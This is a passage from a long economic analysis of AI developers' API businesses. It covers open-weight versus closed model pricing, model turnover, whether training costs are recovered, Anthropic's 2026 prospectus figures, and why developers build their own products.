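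Putting 1.11 into the rule gives a margin of 90%, or a price about ten times the cost. That is hard to believe of companies that may compete with 20 others to host the same free model. The estimate probably misses customers who take longer than a day or two to respond to a price change. Closed models matter most to the case against the API business, but Demirer and colleagues have no estimate for them, because a closed model sells for nearly the same price everywhere.

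### Cheap open-weight models and their small share

Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 an open-weight model cost about 90% less than a closed one with the same score. Customers still sent most of their tokens to closed models. The researchers say the open-weight share was consistently below 30%, but in their weekly figures it rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falls back to 25% by December. The fall followed the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a closed coding model from Elon Musk's xAI that at least one popular coding app offered for free.

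Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter data and found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open models. So over 95% of spending went to closed models (80 × 6 = 480, compared with 20 × 1 = 20 for open models).

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to an open-weight model whenever one was cheaper and scored better than the closed model they were using. Customers on OpenRouter would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, well over half of what they spent there. Scaled up to the whole market, the savings would have been about $24.8 billion, or 70% of all spending on API use.

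That figure is best taken as a measure of what benchmark scores leave out. Nagle and Yue reassigned customers based only on price and scores. They acknowledge that buyers may care about other things, such as trust in the supplier, the difficulty of switching or a reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not separate these factors. The total also depends on scaling up data from a single marketplace about 200-fold.

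Open-weight models are also behind the best closed ones, though not by much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, which matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a company that refuses to use Chinese models waits almost twice as long for an open-weight model to match a closed one.

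Other measures put the lag at three to ten months. Epoch AI found an average of three months on its general index, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A buyer's own work probably resembles a private test more than a public one. If so, two models with equal public scores may not be equally useful, and some of the savings that Nagle and Yue calculated don't exist.

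The discount on open-weight models may also be smaller near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found open-weight models within two or three points of the leading closed models at 30% to 60% of the price. Mozilla supports open-weight models, so it has no obvious reason to understate their discount. Its comparison covers a few top models, while the 90% figure averages over many, so both can be right.

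Because open-weight models catch up with frontier models in three months and costs fall rapidly, frontier developers have a short time to charge a premium for a better model. After that, they need a new model to keep the premium.

### Turnover and loyalty

Customers on OpenRouter adopt new models quickly. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February. The leading developer also changed. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at half early in 2025. Google's reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then took a large share from both.

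Much of this movement is between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add new use without taking any from other models. These findings compare use before and after a release, so another event at the same time could distort them.

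Fradkin gives an example that is hard to explain if AI models are identical goods. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its reasoning mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still the most popular model in the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini second. Programmers may have noticed a difference the benchmark didn't measure, or the apps may have worked better with Claude.

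Both coding apps, and two chat apps that Fradkin studied, used a mix of models. He calls this multi-homing, but an app can use a mix of models even if each of its users sticks to one.

In the Azure data, the share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% two years later. Most of those companies still sent over 90% of their tokens to one model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that they were trying out the others. But OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so the increase mostly reflects movement between one developer's models. A company that used GPT-4o through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only GPT-4o, so the data give little evidence of how many suppliers companies use.

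### How close tokens are to identical goods

Companies hosting the same open-weight model come closest to selling identical products, yet their prices vary widely. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charge more, so customers are partly paying for speed.

Serving costs can also differ by task. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) ran auctions in which models from the Llama and Qwen families competed to answer mathematics and general questions. The cheapest model of sufficient quality won and was paid a price set by the next cheapest. That price was close to the winner's cost on some tasks but well above it on others, where the next model cost much more to run.

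Among models in general, tokens are much less alike. Demirer and colleagues found that, at almost any score, the most expensive model cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest and still had customers. If buyers saw the two as the same product, nobody would buy the expensive one.

Many models are good enough for easy work such as translation, so customers choose between them on price. In November 2025 the models that customers used for translation had an average score of 0.32 and cost 17 cents per million input tokens, while those used for programming had an average score of 0.51. Frontier developers can charge more for work that is hard enough for the differences between models to matter, but the share of such work shrinks as open-weight models improve.

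These patterns may not hold outside OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market, according to Nagle and Yue. Its customers are mostly small app developers. About half of its tokens go to programming, and another 15% or so go to role-play. Fradkin notes that the popular coding tool Cursor doesn't appear to use it. The data mostly exclude large companies that negotiate discounts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. They also mostly exclude companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, so the measured open-weight share is probably too low.

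OpenRouter is designed to make switching between models easy, and it is most useful to people who want to switch frequently. Large companies with security reviews and long contracts probably switch more slowly, so turnover in these data is likely to be higher than in the rest of the market. Yet even OpenRouter's customers pay several times more for closed models than for open ones.

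## How training costs can turn a profit on tokens into a loss

A model has to earn back its development cost before a rival catches up or its developer replaces it with a newer one. It is like a machine that a factory pays for up front and scraps a year later.

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns a gross margin of 60%. Each dollar of sales leaves 60 cents towards the $2 billion, so the developer needs $3.33 billion of sales to recover its money. Over twelve months that is $278 million a month, and over six it is $556 million. Halving the model's life does as much damage as halving its margin:

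| Gross margin | Monthly sales needed over 12 months | Over 6 months | Over 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $278 million | $556 million | $833 million |
| 30% | $556 million | $1.11 billion | $1.67 billion |

A 60% margin is plausible for a frontier model. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 70% for Claude Opus 4.7.

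But the margin may shrink while the model is still on sale. Suppose a rival matches the model after three months, and the developer has to halve its price to keep selling the same number of tokens. Serving them then takes 80% of the price instead of 40%, so the margin drops from 60% to 20%. To recover $2 billion within the year, the developer now needs initial sales of $741 million a month instead of $278 million.

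### Amodei's argument that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks models can recover their costs even while their developers report losses. In August 2025, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he gave a simplified example. A developer spends $100 million on training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the developer also spends $1 billion on training the next model, so it loses $800 million. The second model brings in $2 billion in 2025, but a third costs $10 billion to train, and the loss grows to $8 billion.

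| Year | Revenue from the last model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses keep growing, although each finished model has brought in twice what it cost to train. Amodei says this happens because each model is like a separate company, and the developer keeps starting a much bigger one before the last has finished earning money. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," he said in an interview reported by The Decoder, a technology news site.

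In this example the company makes a profit in any year when its training bill less than doubles. If it spent another $10 billion in 2026, the third model would bring in $20 billion and the company would make $10 billion. If it spent $100 billion instead, it would lose $80 billion.

The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 60%, the first model's $200 million of revenue leaves $120 million, only $20 million more than the model cost to train. The company as a whole then loses money if its training bill grows by more than 20% a year. At a margin of 50%, the model only covers its training cost, and below that every model loses money.

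Amodei has since used an example with a 67% gross margin, a figure that *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, disputes. At that margin, a developer that spends $50 billion on serving customers takes in about $150 billion, which leaves $50 billion after it spends another $50 billion on training. At a 30% margin, the same serving costs bring in about $71 billion, and the same training budget leads to a loss of about $29 billion.

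MBI Deep Dives doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI can control how much they earn on tokens or how much they spend on training. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could use profits from its other businesses to sell tokens cheaply. It could also spend $100 billion on training, and its rivals would have to spend a similar amount to keep up. OpenAI told investors it would spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and $65 billion in 2027, about $44 billion more than it had previously planned.

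Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has also climbed, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much each new model cost.

### Whether GPT-5 earned back its research cost

Writing for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested Amodei's argument in *Can AI companies become profitable?* using OpenAI, because it had the most public financial information. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. OpenAI's figures don't separate sales by model, so the researchers counted all the company's sales in those four months, including ChatGPT subscriptions.

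One estimate puts OpenAI's revenue between the launches of GPT-5 and its successor at about $6 billion and the cost of computing to serve users at about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. For research, the estimate includes only the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent between launching o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. By this measure, gross profit had covered less than half of GPT-5's research cost when its successor arrived.

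At the same rate of profit, OpenAI would have needed ten months to cover the $5 billion. A better margin could hardly have made up for the model's short life, because covering $5 billion from $6 billion of sales takes a gross margin of 83%, and software companies typically earn 70% to 80%. Free users explain some of the shortfall, since they took up 40% to 50% of the computing that OpenAI used to run its models. If OpenAI counted the cost of serving them as marketing, its gross profit would be nearly $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion it had to cover.

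The $5 billion research cost is the weakest number in the comparison. It leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 drew on, such as the work behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, but includes work that will also help later models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to assign research to a single model. When they added GPT-5.2's first three months, the research cost rose to more than $7 billion and the gross profit to about $4 billion. They thought another three months of sales might raise gross profit enough to cover the research.

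They also point out that OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year, and they assumed that its research spending was growing 2.3-fold a year. If both rates had continued and the margin had stayed at 30%, gross profit would have caught up with research spending in about three and a half years. A loss on GPT-5 could therefore be a reasonable investment, but only if investors will wait that long.

This is one model from one company, and OpenAI serves an unusually large number of free users. Anthropic depends on them much less, and it had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public.

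### What shortens a model's life

Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Anthropic's revenue also moves quickly to new models. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of the company's current revenue.

Anthropic's customers may stay for years even though each model's life is short. On OpenRouter, most use of one Claude Sonnet model passed to the next. This makes Amodei's accounting look a little too favourable, because much of a new model's revenue comes from customers who used the previous one, and part of the cost of developing it is the cost of keeping them.

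Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another model's outputs. A rival sends the leading model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The rival still needs a base model, but it avoids much of the expense of producing good training examples. Koala, the $100 chatbot in Sernau's memo, learned partly from people's conversations with ChatGPT.

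Through an API, competitors can easily buy a model's answers and train their own models on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would cost about $640,000 at the list price of Opus 5.5. Even ten times that amount would be a very small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

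Developers can forbid distillation in their terms, block suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but they can't sell answers without letting the buyer see them. A copy trained on those answers is usually worse than the original, partly because it learns only from the questions the rival asked. That may be one reason open-weight models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. But a copy that is good enough for customers who want to pay less can still force the original's price down.

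Even without distillation, matching an old model gets cheaper every year as training methods improve. Older research on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, found that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it now falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, including the later stages of training.

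If the whole $2 billion cost of the model in the earlier example fell threefold in a year, a rival could then match the model for $667 million. A 16-fold fall would reduce that to $125 million. The highest estimates probably include some gains from distillation, so they may overstate how cheaply a company could catch up on its own.

### What Anthropic's training figures imply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The document, published on 4 December 2026, gives figures on how Anthropic's models have improved and responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits to slow AI progress for safety reasons. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares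 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these Claude models include some that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total covers the later stages of training, and many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov comments there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

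A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $160 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour for an H100 chip. The chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a run might use 40% of that, so it would take about 70 million chip-hours. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, enough for about fifty such runs. Even if OpenAI's final runs were several times larger than Anthropic's, most of the money probably went on experiments and other development work.

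Developers can benefit from the same research in several models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet came out over eight months, and Radar Digital reports that they were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic got the improvement mostly from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers, and may not have needed to repeat the first stage at full cost.

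But low training costs also help rivals. If most of the billions spent on a frontier model go towards discovering how to build it, a company that learns the methods from published papers or new hires can avoid much of that expense. If Kaplan's figures are right, a single model is more likely to pay for itself, but the cost of training is less likely to keep competitors out.

### If progress slows

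Amodei thinks the losses will end when training bills stop growing. In the podcast, he described developers reaching a point where models can't get any larger, which would leave a large and very profitable business. He also said that models might stop improving, in which case a developer would lose what it had spent on its last, disappointing model, and the business would return to its earlier size.

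*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, an essay on Amodei's argument, warns that if developers stop releasing better models, open-weight ones will catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. Developers would then save on training but lose the lead that lets them charge more than their costs.

Both effects can happen together, so the outcome depends on which is larger. Suppose a developer has sales of $20 billion a year, spends $8 billion on serving customers and $10 billion on training, and makes a profit of $2 billion. Progress then slows, and the developer cuts its training budget to $2 billion while selling the same number of tokens.

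| | Revenue | Serving costs | Training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | $20 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Prices hold | $20 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Prices fall by a quarter | $15 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Prices halve | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $0 |

The developer is better off after the slowdown unless prices fall by more than 40%.

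Prices could fall quickly if progress at the frontier slows. If open-weight models trail the leaders by three months, the gap in quality is whatever the leaders achieved in that time. If progress slows to half its speed, the gap eventually halves too, and if progress stops, the gap closes in about three months. The savings on training may take longer to arrive if the developer has signed long compute commitments.

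No developer can bring about the profitable scenario alone, either. If all of them cut their training budgets, they might all make money, but each would gain by continuing to spend while the others cut back. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up AI development, which gives it little reason to spend less. Limits like those Pachocki proposed could hold down everyone's costs at once, but would also give any developer outside the agreement time to catch up.

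Without a better model than its competitors, a developer that sells only tokens would probably have to pass most of its savings on to customers. It could keep more of them if customers had other reasons to stay. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that models that keep learning as customers use them could provide such a reason, even if the developer isn't ahead. A customer who left would lose whatever the model had learned about their work.

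## What company accounts show about API profits

For years outsiders had to judge developers' profits from leaks, interviews and estimates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares, provides better evidence. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter figures. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but they are more trustworthy than a leak because investors can sue over false figures in a prospectus.

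Anthropic is also a good test case. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part from subscriptions.

| Quarter | Revenue, billions | Operating result, billions | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 | loss | negative |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 | loss | negative |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 | loss | negative |
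| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 | loss | negative |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 | −$1.7 | −35% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 | +$1.0 | 8% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 | −$0.6 | −3% |

The figures for 2026 and the third quarter of 2025 come from the two versions of the prospectus. Fortune (2026) published the second-quarter 2025 figure from documents Anthropic had shown investors. The other two are differences between totals in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and in a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

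Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the seven quarters, April to June, when its sales covered the cost of serving customers, developing new models and paying its staff, with $974 million left over. That result bears on the claim that margins cannot pay for training.

### The $104 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

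Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and an investor lends it $10 billion on terms that entitle the investor to 2% of its shares. The company's value then rises to $1.5 trillion, which makes the 2% worth $30 billion. If the company records the loan at its current value, its debt rises from $10 billion to $30 billion and it reports a $20 billion loss, although no money has left the company. Any further rise in the company's value would increase the reported loss.

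Shareholders do bear a cost, because their stake will shrink when the lenders become part-owners. But that cost depends on the value of Anthropic's shares, not on what the company earns from each token. Mowshowitz treats the notes as already converted in practice. The operating loss for the nine months was only $1.26 billion, so even the $9 billion or so that remains did not come from running the business.

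Anthropic's cash is a better check on whether customers have been paying for its models. Tully reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that it held more than $130 billion at the end of June, about $10 billion less than it had raised from investors since its founding. So in about five years, Anthropic spent roughly $10 billion more than it took in, not counting investors' money, while training every Claude model so far.

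That is a small sum for a frontier developer, though it makes the business look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic has mostly rented its machines, so its suppliers paid for the chips up front. Bills that are not yet due and advance payments from customers also raise a company's cash balance.

### Adjusted and unadjusted margins

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin. It leaves out pay in the form of shares and the cost of a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives this margin as 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Working back from those percentages gives the size of the adjustment:

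| Billions of dollars | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating result | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Costs that the adjusted figure leaves out | about 1.2 | about 3.1 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about 2.2 | about 2.5 |

About $2.0 billion of the costs left out in the third quarter came from the donation scheme, and most of the rest was probably pay in shares. Leaving out the donations is reasonable if they won't recur on that scale. Leaving out pay in shares is harder to defend, because employees would want more cash without it and each new share reduces the existing owners' stake. With only the donation charge left out, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of its revenue, the same as its unadjusted margin in the second quarter.

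Whether a well-known forecast was right also depends on the measure used. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted the third-quarter result using a model that SemiAnalysis had built from estimates of the company's sales and costs. The forecast was more than $1.5 billion above the unadjusted operating result, but it was correct with the donation charge added back.

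In late October, before the amendment, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted margin at 11%. Anthropic's own figures, which replaced these, are slightly better.

### Computing costs and the third quarter

Anthropic defines compute efficiency as its revenue divided by its spending on computing and infrastructure. The inverse, the computing cost per dollar of revenue, fell from about $2.51 in early 2025 to around $1.50 in the second half of that year and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over that period, revenue grew about thirtyfold, while spending on computing grew about sixfold.

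Higher prices can't explain this, since Anthropic had cut the price of Opus. More likely, much of the computing in early 2025 went to research and training, which a developer has to pay for however few customers it has. Sales then grew much faster than those costs. Anthropic also learned to serve each token more cheaply.

In the third quarter the cost went back up to about 58 cents, based on Josh You's figure of nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic blames $5.0 billion of computing rented on short contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost about $3.3 billion on long contracts, and the operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.1 billion.

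This is good evidence for Dylan Patel's view that a shortage of chips benefits those who secured capacity early. It also weakens the argument that scarcity protects developers' margins, because higher rents helped push Anthropic into a loss.

### From total computing to gross margin

It is tempting to subtract 48 cents from a dollar and conclude that Anthropic had a gross margin of 52%. But the 48 cents includes the computing it used for research and training, which gross margin leaves out. The more of its machines were busy training, the higher the margin on what it sold:

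| Share of computing spent on serving customers | Margin after serving, Q2 2026 | Margin after serving, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 42% |
| Three quarters | 64% | 56% |
| Half | 76% | 71% |

So Anthropic kept at least 52 cents of each dollar after paying for the computing that served its customers in the second quarter, and at least about 42 cents in the third. Those minimums are fairly high for a business said to sell a commodity. They are not quite gross margins, because direct costs also include items such as customer support and resellers' commissions.

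The accounts also cover more than the API. Anthropic classes 79% of its revenue as consumption-based, but that category includes both plain API sales and use of its own tools, such as Claude Code, when customers pay by the token. The API's share of revenue is therefore below 79%, possibly far below. If the tools have much higher margins than the API, the combined figures could look healthy even if the API earns little.

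### Sales through cloud companies

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried. All three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing and compete with it. How a developer records these sales changes its reported revenue and margins, even when it earns the same amount.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) uses the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, which accountants call gross booking. OpenAI counts only the part it keeps from some of its partners' sales, which is net booking. If the cloud company takes $20 and the developer's other costs are $50, the two methods give:

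| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's cut | −$20 | |
| Other costs | −$50 | −$50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Margin | 30% | 37.5% |

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that whether a developer should report gross or net revenue depends on whether it is the principal in the sale or only an agent. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate.

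If the cloud companies took an illustrative 20% of their half of Anthropic's sales, net booking would lower its revenue for the first half of 2026 from $16.3 billion to $14.7 billion. Its adjusted operating margin would rise from 10% to 11%, because the same profit would be divided by less revenue, and its computing cost in the second quarter would rise from 48 to about 54 cents per dollar of revenue. Gross booking therefore makes Anthropic look bigger than OpenAI and more efficient in its use of computing, but slightly less profitable. The distortion grows with the real commission.

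The commission also directly affects the API's profitability. Customers of a cloud marketplace can often use Claude without opening an Anthropic account, and Anthropic gives up part of the price in exchange for that convenience.

### Estimates from other sources

Most estimates of gross margin from before the prospectus were lower than its figures suggest. In January 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had cut its forecast for 2025 gross margin to about 40%, some ten percentage points below an earlier target, because serving customers had cost more than it expected. In *Anthropic*, a June note for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) inferred from data on Anthropic's computing that its gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter.

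That is below the 52% left after subtracting all of Anthropic's computing costs, including training. Commissions to cloud companies could explain the gap if Rolfes counted them as a direct cost. Otherwise the estimate was too low.

Anthropic's projections were more hopeful. The company told investors that its gross margin would improve from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The Wall Street Journal and The Information obtained these projections. Anthropic had prepared them while raising money, which gave it a strong incentive to be optimistic.

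SemiAnalysis estimates a gross margin of more than 70% for Claude Opus 4.7, which is higher than most of these figures. The estimate covers only one expensive model, so the whole company's gross margin could still be lower.

In early 2025, DeepSeek published its profit margin on tokens, with enough detail for others to check the calculation. Over one day, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices, those tokens would have sold for $562,027. DeepSeek used about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips on average, which would have cost $87,072 to rent at $2 an hour each. It described this as a profit of 545% on its costs. Other companies measure profit as a share of revenue, which here is about 85%.

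DeepSeek called this margin theoretical. It earned much less because its website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and it gave discounts at night. The calculation also leaves out training, research and staff. Still, DeepSeek would have covered the rent on its chips if customers had paid R1's prices for about a sixth of those tokens. That supports Du's assumption that DeepSeek was not selling R1 at a loss.

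### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its figures come from the press. Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, obtained its audited results for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as reported rather than filed. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion.

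Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites The Information's figures of about $5.7 billion in revenue and an operating margin of about −122% for the first quarter of 2026, which imply a loss of roughly $7 billion. Anthropic, by comparison, lost $1.7 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $4.7 billion, and its margin was −35%. The two companies book revenue differently, so their revenues aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap in losses.

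OpenAI's losses are weak evidence that selling tokens through an API is unprofitable, because the company also serves an enormous number of free ChatGPT users. The losses may come more from the cost of winning consumers than from low API prices. This counts against the idea that developers can escape low API margins by selling products, since OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot, was losing much more than the developer that mainly sold tokens to businesses.

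### What the accounts do to the argument

The claim that margins cannot pay for training has been weakened the most. Anthropic paid for its training out of sales in the second quarter of 2026, and would have done so in the third without the donation charge. Its revenue also grew faster than its spending on computing over most of the period, whereas in Amodei's example each training bill exceeds the income from the last model. Anthropic is only one company, though, and probably the most successful seller of tokens. A developer with a tenth of its sales and a similar training budget would lose heavily.

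The claim that competition will push prices down to cost is much harder to judge, because the behaviour of Anthropic's customers points in both directions. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares a group of customers' spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, was about 900%. The customers it had in September 2025 were therefore spending about nine times as much a year later. Many of them may have left, since the figure is an average for the group, but there can't have been a general move to cheaper models.

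Large companies also have little to gain from switching providers. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that their bills from Anthropic were less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. A rival offering the same service at half the price would save these customers less than 0.05% of their costs, which may not be worth a security review. Application developers have more to gain from switching, because tokens can be one of their largest costs.

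Anthropic's growth slowed when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Mowshowitz thinks the company went through a rough patch in the third quarter, when users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Seasonal habits may also have contributed. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most customers pay by usage and can leave at any time. Anthropic, however, has signed about $895 billion of compute and other commitments. Its revenue is also concentrated, with the top five customers bringing in about 25% over the nine months, according to Sacra, although their share fell to 21% in the third quarter.

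Some customers may be buying tokens to compete with Anthropic. The company disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers breaking its rules. Fried notes that some outside experts believe much of this revenue comes from distillation.

Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, the same usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion, and revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The average customer therefore paid about 3% less for the same mix of tokens, so lower prices can hardly have caused most of the growth in use.

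A small price cut still reduces profit a lot. If Anthropic had sold the same tokens without the price cuts, its adjusted operating margin would have been about 18%, close to the previous quarter's 19%. Nolan attributes the fall to 15% largely to expensive short-term computing. The two explanations can both be right, because the price cuts and computing costs together had a larger effect than the fall in the margin, and Anthropic made up some of the difference by increasing its other costs more slowly than its sales. A further 15% cut in its average price, with usage and costs unchanged, would have eliminated the adjusted profit.

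That could plausibly happen. In Parekh's comparison with chip rents, Anthropic's token prices had fallen 49% since late August, and only about five weeks of the third quarter came after that date. If all of the $600 million came from those five weeks, the same cuts would cost about $1.5 billion, or 9% of revenue, over a full quarter at the same volume. The damage would be smaller if the new models are also cheaper to serve, and Anthropic could recover it if customers respond by using many more tokens. The fourth-quarter accounts will be the first to cover three full months at the lower prices.

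## Why developers build products on their own models

A product can earn more than the tokens it uses because customers compare its price with the cost of the alternative. For example, software that answers shoppers' questions for an online store might make four requests per conversation at 5 cents each, so the application developer pays 20 cents for tokens. The store doesn't see that bill, and might happily pay $1 for each question the software resolves because having an employee do it would cost $5.

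Anthropic could sell such software itself. Suppose the four requests cost it 8 cents to serve. It keeps 12 cents from each conversation through the API, or 92 cents with its own product, before paying for the product's sales staff, customer support and the rest of its software. If a price war halves token prices, Anthropic keeps only 2 cents from the API sale, while the product can still bring in $1.

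But the price war also halves what every application developer pays for tokens, and one of them could offer the store the same service for 60 cents. A product therefore protects a model developer's margin only if customers have a reason to stay.

Narayanan and Kapur note that companies that sell software to businesses have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. They can do this because an extra copy of their software costs almost nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and a program stays useful long enough to spread its cost over many years. AI products clearly lack two of these advantages, since every answer uses computing power and developers must replace their models often. AI developers' margins therefore depend heavily on customers finding it hard to leave.

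Other industries have tried the same move with mixed results. IBM turned to services as computer hardware became a commodity, and eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telephone companies also worked hard to sell more than connections, but the profits went to the companies whose applications ran over their networks.

### Five kinds of protection

Narayanan and Kapur describe five ways AI developers could keep customers and charge them more. Their analysis focuses on business customers, which they expect to provide most of the revenue.

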